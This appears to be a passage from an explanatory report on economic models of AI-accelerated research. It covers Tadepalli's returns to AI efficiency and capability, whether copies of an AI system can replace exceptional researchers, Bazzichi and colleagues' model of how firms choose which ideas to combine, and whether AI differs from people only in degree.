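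The thought experiment is weaker evidence against AI than it seems. A person who knew only the same texts would almost certainly fail too, since physicists needed new mathematics and two centuries of observations to get from Newton to Einstein. The thought experiment suggests that breadth of knowledge cannot replace experiments, but it leaves open whether AI could form the necessary concepts if it had the observations.

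### Can many ordinary researchers replace one exceptional one?

The simplest growth models add up researchers as if they differed only in productivity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that these models imply that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

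*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, even though people differ only modestly in brain size and years of education. This suggests that modestly improving an AI system could increase research output as much as running many more copies of it. The productivity gap doesn't prove that exceptional researchers are irreplaceable, since several hundred ordinary ones might achieve as much.

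Whether many attempts can replace talent depends partly on how easily someone can recognise a good answer. Suppose an ordinary researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the key idea. With 10,000 independent attempts, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. In mathematics, a computer could pick out a correct formal proof from thousands of failures, but in a field where judging an idea takes as much insight as having it, the right answer could go unnoticed.

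Copies of one model are also unlikely to make independent attempts, because they share the same weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether groups of near-identical AI systems can gain from working together as varied groups of people do.

Copying becomes a great advantage once an exceptional AI system exists. A laboratory that hires more people may find someone as good as Radford, but it cannot copy him. If an AI system could do research as well as Radford, its developer could run as many copies as its computers allowed.

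### More AI researchers or more capable ones

Tadepalli replaces the single total of research effort with separate tasks in a model of AI research, where the number of people and the stock of computers are fixed. Tasks cannot easily stand in for one another, so σ is below 1. AI can improve in efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power does on tasks AI can already perform, or in capability, which is the share of tasks AI can perform at all.

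**Efficiency without capability.** Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and σ is 0.61 (Tadepalli's main assumption). However cheap AI becomes, total research effort cannot exceed about six times what people could do alone, because people still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

Suppose the available computers can do as much work as 1,000 people, and there are also 1,000 human researchers. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so total effort can never exceed that of 2,000 people.

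A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both kinds of improvement. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, similar to r, and both returns must be above 1.

1. The return on efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07.
2. For capability, he uses METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes a little under half of that growth to better software.
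3. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work each doubling automates. The answer is about 60 per cent of what people still do, which leads to a return of 3.45.

Tadepalli varied these inputs across their plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of his simulations, both returns were above 1. In 37 per cent only the return for capability was, in 7 per cent only the return for efficiency was, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither was. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate it. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

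The capability estimate depends on METR's test tasks having a similar mix of lengths to the tasks in real AI research. If research contains more very long tasks, each doubling automates less of it. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, the figure is about 30 per cent instead of 60. He also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and a shortage of it could prevent an acceleration even if both returns were high.

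The model helps show when additional AI labour would change the law of growth, but it cannot represent research that people cannot do, because its capability measure counts only tasks that people can already do. It would treat an AI system with far better judgement than any person as only more efficient at choosing research directions. The model therefore still has the problem of the first-year students within each task, because it allows enough poor work to replace excellent work.

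### Which ideas get combined?

AI could also change research by changing which ideas people try to combine. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that create innovations by combining existing ideas, some closely related and others from distant fields. Distant combinations succeed less often, but those that succeed add more to knowledge and open up more opportunities for later research. A successful firm has a monopoly until another firm's innovation replaces its own.

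They assume that AI performs a given share of research tasks, makes research cheaper, and raises the chance of success most for distant combinations. These effects could encourage firms to be more ambitious as AI does more of the work. But AI also helps their competitors, and a distant combination gives those competitors more to build on. A firm may therefore choose a safer project because it expects to keep its monopoly longer.

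In Bazzichi and colleagues' main simulation, firms combine increasingly distant ideas until AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, and then become more cautious. Knowledge still grows faster throughout, because innovations become more frequent. With other assumptions, firms become more cautious once AI does about 25 per cent of the tasks, and knowledge grows fastest when AI does about 70 per cent. These percentages only illustrate what can happen, since the inputs were chosen, not estimated from data.

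They also find that firms choose projects that are too cautious for society as a whole, because firms don't count the benefits that other people get from later discoveries. This holds if each innovation adds less than about 172 per cent to the stock of knowledge, a condition that almost any real innovation meets. The result assumes that the number of firms and AI's share of the work are fixed.

The prediction that AI at first encourages distant combinations follows from the assumption that AI helps most with those combinations. Evidence from AlphaFold and published papers is mixed on whether it does. Bazzichi and colleagues also describe models by Joshua Gans with the reverse order, in which moderately capable AI favours incremental research and only highly capable AI encourages novelty. The part about competition may also apply less to universities, where researchers don't usually need a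 monopoly to benefit from a discovery.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

One objection to the question is that AI only offers more of what people already have, such as speed, memory and numbers. A person with a pencil and unlimited time and paper could follow every step of a computer program, so in principle people could reach any result that AI can compute. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a critique of Bostrom's book, also doubts that we can fully separate individual from collective intelligence. On its account, people became intelligent as individuals because they needed to understand and plan with one another. If so, there is no sharp distinction between a better mind and a larger group.

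The objection works against any absolute version of the claim about new reach, but it allows people unlimited time, which makes the test too easy to pass. If an AI system thought a million times as fast as a person, one day of its work would take a person more than 2,700 years. Adding people would not shorten that time if each step depended on the last. Genewein and colleagues ask a more sensible question, which is what a given number of people could do by a given date. By that standard, a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind when it is too large for that many people to make up by that date.

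The objection works less well against the claim about the law of growth, because whether research effort ultimately depends on population or on investment is a question about what drives it, not how much of it there is. The answer may still matter less than it seems. If people always had to do 1 per cent of research tasks, they would eventually limit growth, but with σ at 0.5, Tadepalli's formula gives a limit of 10,000 times what they could do alone.

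A small difference in degree can also determine which law applies. If the lower of Tadepalli's two returns is 0.95, progress eventually slows, and if it is 1.05, progress keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. The two cases could look almost identical over a single year.
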